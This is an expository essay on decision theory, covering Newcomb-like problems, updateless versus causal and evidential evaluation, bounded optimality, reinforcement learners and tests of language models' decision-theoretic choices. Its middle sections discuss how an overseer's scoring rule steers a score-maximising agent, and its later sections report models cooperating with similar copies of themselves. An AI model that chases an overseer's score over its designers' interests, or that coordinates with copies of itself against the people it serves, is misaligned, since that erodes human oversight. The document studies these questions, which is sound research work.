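MacDermott and colleagues apply all six evaluations to Newcomb's problem, the prisoner's dilemma between twins, and Transparent Newcomb, in which both boxes are clear. In their version of Transparent Newcomb, the predictor fills the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box if it saw that the box was full.

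| Evaluation | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful evidential | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateful causal | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful logical | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defect |
| Updateless logical | One box | One box | Cooperate |

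Ordinary evidential and causal decision theory are the updateful versions, and functional decision theory is the updateless logical one. MacDermott and colleagues had not seen the updateful logical version in the literature. It gives the same three verdicts as evidential decision theory, but they expect the two theories to disagree about the share-trading program that receives a message about a scandal.

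The verdicts on Transparent Newcomb depend only on whether the evaluation is updateful. An agent who sees a full box can have $1,000,000 or $1,001,000, so every updateful evaluation favours taking both. An updateless evaluation compares whole rules. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the four possible rules earn on average:

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
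| Take one | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | $10,010 |

To get this ranking, the analyst has to stop conditioning on what the agents saw, as well as move from acts to rules. Suppose she compares rules but interviews only agents who saw a full box. Those whose rule was to take one box have $1,000,000 and those whose rule was to take both have $1,001,000, so the two-boxing rule looks better. She misses that 99 in 100 agents with the one-boxing rule saw a full box, compared with 1 in 100 of those with the two-boxing rule.

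The twins show the opposite limitation. They observe nothing relevant, so it makes no difference whether the evaluation is updateful. Even when the causal analyst judges the rule, she recommends defecting, because physically changing one twin's rule does not change the other's.

### Hiding a low card

An act and the rule behind it can also get different verdicts in a card game that Demski and Garrabrant describe. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars, and Bob's payoff gives him a reason to state exactly what he believes. Bob is good at reasoning about how Alice plays.

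Suppose Alice draws a low card and hides it. If Bob knows that she always hides her card, he says one half, and she loses 25 cents. Showing him the card would have cost her nothing. An analyst who judges the act given the card Alice saw will say that she wasted 25 cents.

However, if Alice's rule were to show low cards, Bob would know that a hidden card was high. She would lose nothing with a low card and $1 with a high one, an average loss of 50 cents. Her actual rule costs her 25 cents whichever card she draws. The analyst should therefore approve of the rule, even though it cost Alice money this time and she will never play again.

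### Which rules have a definite value?

Evaluating a rule requires knowing what would happen to agents with every rule under comparison. Some descriptions of Transparent Newcomb don't settle this. As we saw, a predictor that simply forecasts the act is always wrong about an agent that takes one box only when the million is missing. There is a less obvious problem with the agent that takes one box only when the million is there:

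| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Contents that make the forecast true |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | Full |
| Take both | Take both | Empty |
| Take one | Take both | Full or empty |
| Take both | Take one | Neither |

Whichever forecast the predictor makes about the agent that takes one box only when it is full will come true. The agent wins $1,000,000 if the predictor expects one-boxing and $1,000 if it expects two-boxing, and the problem doesn't determine which it expects. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a predictor who reveals its forecasts can control such an agent by choosing among the forecasts that would come true.

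Some authors deal with the contrary agent by forbidding its rule. This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't determine the winnings of the agent that makes either forecast come true. MacDermott and colleagues use a version that avoids both difficulties, because the forecast depends on what the agent would do on seeing a full box. The agent's rule settles that, whatever the agent goes on to see. Their graph would contain a loop if the forecast both depended on the act and influenced it. Making the forecast depend on the rule avoids the loop, so each of the four rules has one expected value.

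The analyst also needs to know how agents come to face the problem. In MacAskill's best-known objection to functional decision theory, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because a simulation of the agent took the right-hand box. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases.

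Functional decision theory recommends the left-hand box. Agents whose rule is to take it even when they see a bomb in it almost never see one, and they save $100. Averaged over everyone who meets the predictor, the rule is better unless dying is worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. MacAskill finds the recommendation absurd because the agent can see the bomb. He holds that an agent who is certain what each option will bring should take the best one.

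Abram Demski replied to him that nobody should state a decision problem without having in mind a way to predictably put agents into it, which he calls the problem's "construction". The bomb story includes a predictor with a known error rate, so he thinks we may evaluate a rule over all the cases the construction produces. Another reader noticed that the story doesn't specify whether the simulated agent saw a bomb. If it didn't, the predictor never learned what the agent would do on seeing one, and a rule of taking the left-hand box anyway brings a risk of burning and no benefit.

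An analyst needs the construction to judge the rule, which has no definite expected utility without it, but not to judge what this agent did. The bomb was there, and taking the left-hand box was a terrible act. Demski's reply is a good defence of the rule, but it doesn't make the act look better.

### Agents that act more than once

When an agent acts repeatedly, an evidential analyst must also decide how much of its behaviour to treat as evidence. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) identifies two natural ways to extend evidential decision theory to this case. One treats only the agent's next act as evidence. The other treats its whole future policy as evidence, including what it would do in situations that may never arise.

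In their example, a parasite makes people fond of cats and causes unpleasant symptoms. A man can pay a doctor to test for it and remove it. Later he may come across a kitten, but he would decline to pet it because petting it would be evidence that he has the parasite.

Suppose half of all people have the parasite, and 80% of them would pet a kitten, compared with 20% of everyone else. The parasite does 10 units of harm and the doctor costs 3. If the analyst ignores how the man would respond to a kitten until one appears, she thinks he is 50% likely to have the parasite, and the visit is worth 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 2. If she already counts the fact that he wouldn't pet a kitten as evidence, the probability falls to 20%, and the visit is worth 0.2 × 10 − 3 = −1. So even before a kitten appears, the two evidential theories disagree about whether he should see the doctor.

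Causal decision theory has only one natural extension. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent's next observation has the same probability whether the analyst sets only the next act or every act from then on. She learns nothing about anything earlier by setting a later act, so the man's attitude to kittens gives her no reason to think he is healthy, and she approves of the visit.

This is compatible with the case of the thousand agents, where the causal verdict on the habit differs from the causal verdict on the act, because the analyst sets different things in each analysis. Everitt and colleagues set the acts that a policy prescribes but leave unchanged the hidden state that the predictor read. If the analyst forced a habitual two-boxer to take one box every time, without changing its habit, it would still find empty boxes. MacDermott and colleagues set the rule itself, which affects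 the prediction. A causal verdict on an agent's "policy" could therefore be about either the prescribed acts or the rule.

Everitt and colleagues also give an example in which a causal agent would pay to choose as an evidential agent does. Before facing Newcomb's problem, an agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that makes it owe $2,000 if it takes both boxes. An evidential agent would take one box anyway, so it doesn't sign. A causal agent signs if the predictor has not yet made its prediction. Under the contract, taking both boxes leaves it $1,000 worse off than taking one, so it takes one and almost certainly ends up with $700,000 instead of $1,000. By the causal standard, signing and then taking one box are both correct acts.

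### If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?

One-boxers taunt two-boxers by asking why they aren't rich. *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (Lewis 1981) gives the two-boxers' usual reply, that they never had a million to refuse, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational".

Lewis did not think this reply should convince a one-boxer. He asked whether everybody could at least agree that a good enough predictor can reward irrationality, whatever rationality turns out to be. To test this, he imagined a predictor who announces that he will fill the box if and only if he predicts the choice that is irrational by evidential decision theory. Let g again be how much more probable the agent thinks a full box is if she takes one box than if she takes both, so that the choices tie when g is 0.001. There are three possibilities:

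- If g is below 0.001, taking one box is irrational, so the predictor rewards one-boxing. The agent knows this, so g must be close to 1.
- If g is exactly 0.001, neither choice is irrational, so the predictor never fills the box, and g must be close to 0.
- If g is above 0.001, taking both boxes is irrational, so the predictor rewards two-boxing, and g must be close to −1.

No predictor can reward evidentially irrational acts in a way the agent foresees, because announcing a reward for an act makes it evidentially rational. One-boxers can therefore consistently deny that irrationality could be foreseeably rewarded, and Lewis calls the dispute a standoff. *Richness and rationality* (2018) also maintains that the argument from riches fails to settle the matter.

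Lewis's proof does not rule out surprise rewards, which matter to an analyst whose agents may know nothing about the predictor. Suppose an agent thinks that its choice has nothing to do with what is in the box, so that g is 0. Taking one box is then irrational by the agent's own beliefs, but the predictor can still richly reward the agent for doing so. The same act is rational if the analyst evaluates it evidentially with her own beliefs, which include the predictor's policy.

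Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, objects to the phrase "rewarding irrationality" because the predictor pays for predicted one-boxing, whether or not it is rational. Greene doesn't think the million vindicates evidential decision theory either, because its followers do badly in Transparent Newcomb. *Riches and Rationality* makes a similar point with two game-show contestants. Chloe, who took both boxes, complains that Erica had more money in front of her. When Erica is unmoved, Chloe reminds her of an earlier game in which both boxes were transparent. Erica should take both boxes in that game according to evidential decision theory, and the contestants who would take only one end up richer than she does.

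Greene compares the dispute to a disagreement about the design of a drug trial. In Newcomb's problem, if the experimenter varies the act and holds everything else fixed, those who take both boxes do better by $1,000. If she varies the decision theory that people follow, those whose theory recommends taking one box do far better. In the smoking gene case, neither the act nor the theory affects who has the gene, so both experiments favour smoking. In Death in Damascus, an experiment on theories favours one that recommends paying for the coin, since those who toss it survive more often. Greene finds it less clear that an experiment on acts would favour paying.

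He prefers to vary the theory. He thinks the most rational decision-makers are those who still do best when we remove all differences in ability, belief and luck. This idea is attractive, but the experiments don't support it over the rival view that rationality concerns the act. A two-boxer can predict the results of both experiments and still hold the rival view. The riches of one-boxers show that one-boxing is the better rule to have, which two-boxers such as Joyce already accept.

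### Fair comparisons

Comparing agents by their winnings also requires a fair problem. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in it, though they admit they can't define the class of fair problems precisely. Greene requires that the conditions for reward and punishment make no essential reference to the agent's decision theory. MacAskill mentions a world in which people burn followers of functional decision theory at the stake. That world is unfair by either test, so we can't judge how well those followers choose by what happens to them there.

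The case of the thousand agents fails Yudkowsky and Soares's test if we apply it to what each agent actually did. Of the 500 who took one box, 495 left with $1,000,000 and five with nothing, although they all behaved the same way. The case passes Greene's test, because agents with the same habit get the same treatment whatever theory they hold, if any. It seems fair for judging habits, since the predictor responds only to how the habit inclines an agent to act. But it isn't fair for judging acts, because agents who took one box mostly had more money available to them than agents who took both.

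The predictor who fills boxes for Scots also passes Greene's test, but an analyst who compares average winnings there will mainly learn which agents are Scottish. A useful comparison requires both a fair reward condition and agents who are alike in everything else that affects the payoff.

MacAskill also objects to the claim that functional decision theory gets the most utility in fair problems. Two-boxers say that their act has the higher expected utility in Newcomb's problem, and one-boxers say the same of theirs. They disagree about how to calculate expected utility, so neither side can use its own calculation to show that it wins.

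### Judging a program by how well it performs

The difference between acts and procedures matters more in practice when agents have limited time and ability. As Greene points out, an act has the same results whatever process selects it, so the best move is the same for a slow chess player as for a fast one, though the best way of choosing moves may be quite different for each. MacAskill says he relies mostly on rules of thumb and is glad not to follow any of the standard decision theories, since his brain couldn't handle the calculations.

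In the 1990s the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian made this way of judging programs precise, under the name "bounded optimality". The analyst specifies a machine, a class of environments and a utility function. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that the machine can run has a higher expected utility in those environments. Finding the best program is usually too hard, so they also defined a weaker standard. Roughly, a program meets it if, when run on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would do at least as well on large enough problems as any rival on the original machine.

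Suppose a machine can run either of two chess programs. The thorough one loses 30% of its games on time and wins 90% of the rest, so it wins 0.7 × 90% = 63% overall. The quick one always finishes and wins 70%. An analyst reviewing the quick program's games will find many moves that the thorough program would have improved on. She can fault each of those moves and still say that the quick program was the better one to run. The quick program is bounded optimal only if no other program the machine could run would win more than 70%.

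By this standard, a habit can be the best procedure an agent could have, even if it sometimes produces bad acts. But the verdict depends on which environments the analyst includes and how often each occurs. If the chess games allowed twice as much time, the thorough program might win more.

The evaluation also depends on whether the evaluator is choosing a decision procedure for an agent or learning which one the agent uses. MacAskill says that if his daughter might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope that she follows evidential decision theory, but if he knew that she didn't have the gene, he would hope that she follows causal decision theory. The first hope makes sense only as a hope for good news, since teaching her evidential decision theory wouldn't remove the gene. Someone choosing what to teach her, or which program to run, needs to evaluate each procedure by its effects,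 as causal decision theory evaluates acts.

All these comparisons replace one agent with another and keep the rest of the world the same, which, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, presupposes a boundary between agent and world. That boundary is obvious for a program running on a known machine. For other agents, the verdict can depend on where the analyst draws it. MacAskill suggests that a predictor might go by how someone has chosen in the past. Suppose it keeps a logbook of each agent's choices, and the analyst replaces a habitual two-boxer with a habitual one-boxer. If the logbook counts as part of the world, the one-boxer inherits a record of two-boxing, opens an empty box and would have done better to take both. If it counts as part of the agent, the one-boxer brings a record of one-boxing and finds the million. A manager hiring a replacement for tomorrow should hold the old logbook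 fixed, but a parent deciding what habits to teach a child should not, because the child's habits will determine what the predictor records.

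## What happens when an agent is rewarded according to an outside evaluation?

So far, the analyst's evaluation has made no difference to the agent. A habitual one-boxer wins the same million whether or not the analyst approves. But if somebody rewards agents according to the evaluation, the agents have a reason to do whatever it ranks highest.

*Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) models an overseer who watches an agent act, estimates how much utility resulted, and gives the agent that estimate as its score. Utility here means utility to whoever designed the system, while the agent's only goal is a high score. Oesterheld has in mind reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards, but he notes that voters do something similar when they reward or punish a government for its record.

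Two decision theories are now at work. If o is what the overseer observes besides the act, she can calculate the score r in either of two ways:

- evidentially: r = E[U | a, o]
- causally: r = E[U | do(a), o]

The agent doesn't know in advance what the overseer will observe, so it has to estimate its score, R. It can do this evidentially, using E[R | a], or causally, using E[R | do(a)]. If the agent and the overseer use different decision theories, the agent's behaviour may fit either theory, depending on what the overseer can see.

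### An overseer who sees the money

Suppose the overseer in Newcomb's problem counts the agent's winnings before she gives the score. Knowing the act then tells her nothing more about how much utility resulted. Oesterheld expresses this as two conditions:

E[U | a, o] = E[U | o] and E[U | do(a), o] = E[U | o]

Her two formulas therefore give the same score, and her theory makes no difference. To choose an act, the agent averages over what she might observe:

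- evidential agent: E[R | a] = Σ P(o | a) · E[U | a, o] = E[U | a]
- causal agent: E[R | do(a)] = Σ P(o | do(a)) · E[U | do(a), o] = E[U | do(a)]

The last step in each line uses the law of total expectation, by which your present estimate of a quantity equals the average of the estimates you expect to make after learning more. Each agent therefore maximises the designer's utility according to its own decision theory.

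Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time. An evidential agent expects a score of 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000 from taking only the opaque box and 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000 from taking both, so it takes only the opaque box. A causal agent that thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty expects 500,000 from taking only that box and 501,000 from taking both, so it takes both.

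Neither of Oesterheld's two conditions implies the other. Suppose the transparent box always holds $1,000, and a perfect predictor puts $1,000 in the opaque box only if it forecasts one-boxing. Every agent leaves with $1,000, so an overseer who hears only what the agent did learns nothing about its winnings, and the evidential condition holds. The causal condition fails because taking both boxes is $1,000 better by the causal standard.

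### An overseer who sees only the act

Now suppose the winnings go straight into a fund that the overseer never sees. She has only the act to go on:

E[U | a, o] = E[U | a] and E[U | do(a), o] = E[U | do(a)]

Each act now has a fixed score that the agent can work out beforehand. An evidential overseer scores taking one box at 900,000 and taking both at 101,000. A causal overseer who thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty scores taking one at 500,000 and taking both at 501,000. Only the act affects the score, so E[R | a] = E[R | do(a)] and the agent's own decision theory makes no difference to its choice.

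A causal agent with an evidential overseer therefore takes one box. It can still believe that taking both would have put another $1,000 in the fund, but it wants the score, not the money. Similarly, an evidential agent with a causal overseer takes both boxes.

Oesterheld's results for all eight combinations are as follows, with the choice in Newcomb's problem added:

| What the overseer sees | Agent's theory | Overseer's theory | Theory the behaviour fits | Choice |
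|---|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome | Causal | Evidential | Causal | Both boxes |
| The outcome | Causal | Causal | Causal | Both boxes |
| The outcome | Evidential | Evidential | Evidential | One box |
| The outcome | Evidential | Causal | Evidential | One box |
| Only the act | Causal | Evidential | Evidential | One box |
| Only the act | Causal | Causal | Causal | Both boxes |
| Only the act | Evidential | Evidential | Evidential | One box |
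| Only the act | Evidential | Causal | Causal | Both boxes |

### Overseers who see something in between

Oesterheld proves results only for these two extremes, and says that real overseers may draw on both sources. It is easy to extend the example to one such case. Suppose the overseer sees the money with probability q and otherwise sees only the act. If the agent is causal and she is evidential, its expected scores are:

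- one box: q × 500,000 + (1 − q) × 900,000
- both boxes: q × 501,000 + (1 − q) × 101,000

The agent takes one box unless q is above 99.875%. If the agent is evidential and the overseer causal, it takes one box as long as q is above 0.125%. So when the two disagree, the agent takes one box for nearly every value of q, because one-boxing comes out 799,000 ahead in the evidential calculation and only 1,000 behind in the causal one.

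An overseer can also know something about the agent that the agent doesn't know. Suppose she never sees the money but knows the trait that the predictor tried to read, and the predictor misreads one agent in ten. As with the habits earlier, once she knows the trait, the agent's choice gives her no further evidence about the money. She therefore gives the agent a reward 1,000 higher for taking both boxes than for taking one, whichever decision theory she uses.

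An evidential agent that can't observe its own trait, but thinks its act will match the trait 99% of the time, expects 892,000 from taking one box and 109,000 from taking both. A causal agent that thinks it is equally likely to have either trait expects 500,000 and 501,000. The first agent takes one box and the second takes both, so the agent's theory determines the choice even though the overseer saw only the act. Oesterheld's result doesn't cover this case, because he assumes that any private information the overseer has is unrelated to the act. Anyone who wants the overseer's theory to determine the choice therefore has to limit what the overseer knows about the agent as well as what she sees of the outcome.

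### The causal overseer's dilemma

A causal decision theorist agrees that an agent who has just taken both boxes probably found the opaque one empty. If asked to estimate the agent's winnings, she would say $101,000, as an evidential decision theorist would. She only denies that the agent should use this figure when choosing. But an agent that maximises its score will base its choice on whatever figure she rewards it with.

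If the evaluator sees only the act and gives a reward of 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both, her rewards are accurate on average, but the agent takes one box, which she considers a mistake. If she gives 500,000 and 501,000 instead, the agent takes both, but one-boxers get 400,000 too little and two-boxers get 400,000 too much. Oesterheld thinks she might prefer these inaccurate rewards, since her main aim is arguably to get the agent to choose correctly.

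If the overseer waits until she has seen the money, her scores will be accurate by either formula, but the agent's own decision theory will determine its choice. Oesterheld therefore advises designers who want the overseer to settle questions of decision theory to have her assign scores before she learns anything about the outcome, even though less accurate scores may slow the agent's learning. If designers want her to use both the outcome and the act, they need to make sure that she and the agent follow the same theory.

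An evidential overseer has no such dilemma, because the estimate she thinks is most accurate is also the one she wants the agent to act on.

The model covers only a single decision, though that decision can be the choice of a whole policy. The agent already has a causal model of its situation and knows what the overseer will see, so the result does not describe how the agent would learn these things. The agent and the overseer must both calculate some kind of expected utility, which excludes an overseer who rewards honesty whatever its consequences. Oesterheld also leaves out the logical dependence between copies of the same algorithm, though he expects his results to hold if one adds it to the graph.

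### Learning from what has worked

Oesterheld leaves open which decision theory, if any, describes existing reinforcement learning programs. Many of them have no model of what causes what and calculate neither E[R | a] nor E[R | do(a)]. They try different actions and repeat the ones that led to high reward.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, considers the simplest such procedure, the "law of effect". Faced with a problem like Newcomb's, the learner repeats whatever action was followed by high rewards in similar problems. He shows that this leads to the choices of evidential decision theory, and calls the proof trivial. For example, a learner that has faced the 90% predictor many times and kept a record will find that its average winnings are close to $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both, so it takes one. An analyst who averages other agents' winnings makes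 the same comparison.

Mayer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) ran an early experiment, reported in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, that put basic learning programs into versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. In both, the programs learned to choose the acts with the highest expected utility.

The result depends on what the learner records and what the predictor predicts. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies programs that estimate the value of each act, usually choose the act with the highest estimate, and sometimes try the others. The predictor responds to the program's policy, which here means its probability of choosing each act.

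They give the example of self-driving cars. Suppose that in a trial, a car decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively, and other drivers don't know which it has chosen. Careful driving will probably do better, because the car has fewer accidents. But once many self-driving cars are on the road and people know that they always drive carefully, other drivers cut in front of them, and careful driving becomes slower and less safe than the trial suggested.

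In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the clear box is worth 5 and the opaque box, if full, is worth 10. If the program takes one box with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p, independently of what the program goes on to do. The expected rewards are:

- taking one box: 10p
- taking both boxes: 10p + 5
- following the policy: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5p + 5

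The best policy is to take one box every time, which earns 10 a turn. But whatever its current policy, the program earns 5 more on average when it takes both boxes. For example, at p = 0.9 it averages 9 for one box and 14 for both. It therefore takes both more often, which makes the predictor fill the box less often, and the program ends up earning only 5 a turn.

Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this. If such a program keeps exploring, its estimates become accurate, and it settles on a policy, then that policy must be ratifiable. The only ratifiable policy here is always taking both boxes. A program that stops exploring can end up taking one box every time. It may then never learn that taking both would earn more, and will keep earning 10.

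The same program would learn to take one box if the predictor forecast the act itself with 90% accuracy and the program could not randomise unpredictably. Taking one box would then average 0.9 × 10 = 9, and taking both would average 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 5 = 6. So an analyst who watched the program with this predictor would call it evidential, and an analyst who watched it with a predictor that responds only to the policy would call it causal, though the program uses its records the same way in both cases. With the second predictor, the program's random trials work like an experiment that assigns acts by coin toss after the boxes are full.

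A program facing the same predictor reaches a different conclusion if it records how well whole policies do instead of single acts. It averages 10 while it always takes one box and 5 while it always takes both. Bell and colleagues report that earlier work, including Oesterheld's on the law of effect, mostly studied learners that estimate the value of what they choose in this way, and found that they converge on the option with the highest evidential expected utility.

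### Learners that never settle

Some learners never settle on a policy. In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, a program chooses between two cities and gets a reward of 10 if it survives. Death goes to each city with the same probability as the program does. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A program that nearly always picks the city with the higher estimated value can't follow that policy, so it never settles.

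A program whose choices depend more smoothly on its estimates can do better. Bell and colleagues tested one on an uneven version of Death in Damascus, in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. If q is the probability of going to Aleppo, Aleppo is worth 10 − 5q and Damascus is worth 10q. These are equal at q = 2/3, which is also the best policy. Over many thousands of simulated runs, the program reliably learned this policy as long as it reduced its randomness slowly enough.

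In a version of rock-paper-scissors, even this program seemed unable to settle. A win was worth 1 and a loss −10, and the opponent chose each move with the same probability as the program. In simulations, a program that nearly always picked the move with the highest estimate kept switching its favourite move, at longer and longer intervals. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither kind of program converges in this game. An analyst can still evaluate any one of the program's moves, but the program has no settled behaviour from which she could infer which theory it fits.

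### An agent that already knows the predictor

An agent can avoid the loss in Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem by evaluating policies directly. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that does this. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of choice for agents that can't assign a probability to every possibility. Where an infra-Bayesian agent has no basis for a probability, it ranks policies by how they would do in the worst case.

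In their experiment, the clear box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor forecasts one-boxing. The agent chooses a probability p of taking one box, and the predictor has an accuracy α between 0.5 and 1. It forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α), so at α = 1 it matches the agent's policy and at α = 0.5 it guesses at random. A policy's expected winnings in dollars are:

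10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p)

These winnings rise with p if α is above 0.55 and fall with p if α is below. If the predictor is 90% accurate, always taking one box earns $9 on average and always taking both earns $2. Aryal and colleagues ran simulations at different levels of predictor accuracy, averaging over 1,000 episodes, and found that the agent consistently chose the best policy.

The agent didn't learn this policy from experience. Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and they say that in this setting there is nothing to learn. There was no worst case to guard against either, so the agent was simply comparing expected winnings. Any program that knew the formula and searched over p would have chosen the same policy. (In a separate experiment with slot machines, the agent did learn.)

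Aryal and colleagues claim that their agent takes one box "for the correct reason", whereas an evidential agent does so without accurately modelling what causes what. Their design may support this claim, but their results can't, because an evidential agent would also take one box, as they acknowledge.

### Asking language models for verdicts

Researchers can test language models by describing a decision problem and asking what someone should do. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues assembled a set of questions about problems like Newcomb's. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues write in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) that Oesterheld and colleagues were the first to establish that more capable models tend to view evidential decision theory more favourably. Kundu and colleagues also quote Anthropic, which reported the same correlation in its 2026 evaluation of the model Claude Opus 4.7.

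Emery Cooper looked at the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with the evidential answer, leaving aside some that seemed unsuitable. Of the remaining 17:

- 13 were questions on which, in Cooper's view, evidential decision theory, its updateless version and functional decision theory all give the same answer;
- two separated ordinary evidential decision theory from the other two;
- one separated evidential from functional decision theory, because the question mentioned the evidential theory by name;
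- one was unclear.

So most of these answers don't suggest that the model prefers functional to evidential decision theory, and not all of them suggest causal reasoning. One of the 13 questions resembles the smoking case. Cooper thinks that functional decision theory and evidential decision theory with the tickle defence would both choose the equivalent of smoking, but Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of abstaining. Evidential decision theory without the tickle defence recommends abstaining, so an answer that lowers the model's evidential score may come from applying a simple version of that theory.

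The questions that Cooper left aside accounted for 16 of the model's partly non-evidential responses. They ask about attitudes, and someone can give the "causal" answer without accepting causal decision theory. In an example from the comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Alice is writing a program that will learn to behave as causal decision theory prescribes, and her AI assistant notices. When asked whether the assistant must warn her, Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times, which counts as the causal answer. But an assistant could believe that evidential decision theory is correct and still see no duty to warn her. Cooper suspects that Anthropic's published score included such questions, which would make the model look less evidential than it is.

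Even a perfect set of questions would mainly show which verdicts a model gives about cases described to it. A student can write a good essay defending one-boxing and still take both boxes, and a model that gives the evidential answer may be repeating an argument it has read.

### Watching language models choose

Kundu and colleagues had nine language models make their own choices in a prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, using scores from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and collected ten decisions from each model at each score.

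Under a causal evaluation, the score is irrelevant and a player should always defect, but under an evidential evaluation the score matters if it is evidence of what the other player will do. With the payoffs of the earlier game between twins, cooperating is then better if the other player has a more than 50% chance of matching the player's move and otherwise defects. If the other player otherwise makes the opposite move, the chance of matching must be above 75%.

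When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When the instructions gave a similarity score, six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, including 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80%, doing so 70% of the time, but went back to defecting at higher scores, which fits neither theory. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout.

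These choices alone don't show how the models made them. A model that cooperates at 90% might be calculating evidential expected utility, assuming that both players run the same algorithm, or habitually cooperating with anything described as similar.

Kundu and colleagues therefore also examined the reasoning that the models wrote before choosing, using another model to check it for 17 possible justifications. Nearly all the models gave weight to their own payoff, and few mentioned the total payoff to both players. As the score rose, the models argued more often that similar reasoners will reach the same conclusion, in up to 96% of cases. Kundu and colleagues also read some examples themselves and found that several models had treated the score as the probability of a matching move and used it to calculate an expected value. Most assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. GPT 5.4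 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence, and defected for that reason.

The models' written justifications are better evidence about their decision procedures than their choices are, though a justification need not describe the process that produced the choice. When the payoffs changed, the models' choices changed much as an expected-value calculation would predict, and the match was closer when the models reasoned for longer. But some models cooperated less when the instructions gave the degree of difference instead of the degree of similarity, although the two convey the same information.

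In the most revealing test, Kundu and colleagues told the models that the similarity score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. Such a score is no evidence of what the other player will do, so an evidential player should ignore it. Of the five models tested this way, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised the scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the random score was 100%. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to random scores much as they did to meaningful ones. Three models, including Gemini 3 Flash, also cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

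A model that responds this way can make the choice evidential decision theory recommends whenever the score is informative, without weighing evidence. To test whether it is weighing evidence, an analyst has to change whether the score is informative while keeping the number the same, and see whether the choice changes.

An analyst also has to decide whose evidence to use. Suppose Gemini 3 Flash plays GPT 5.4 mini and sees a similarity score of 90%. If it takes the score at face value, cooperation has the higher evidential expected utility. An analyst who knows that GPT 5.4 mini defects at every score will rank defection higher by the same theory, because cooperating against a defector yields 0 and defecting yields 1.
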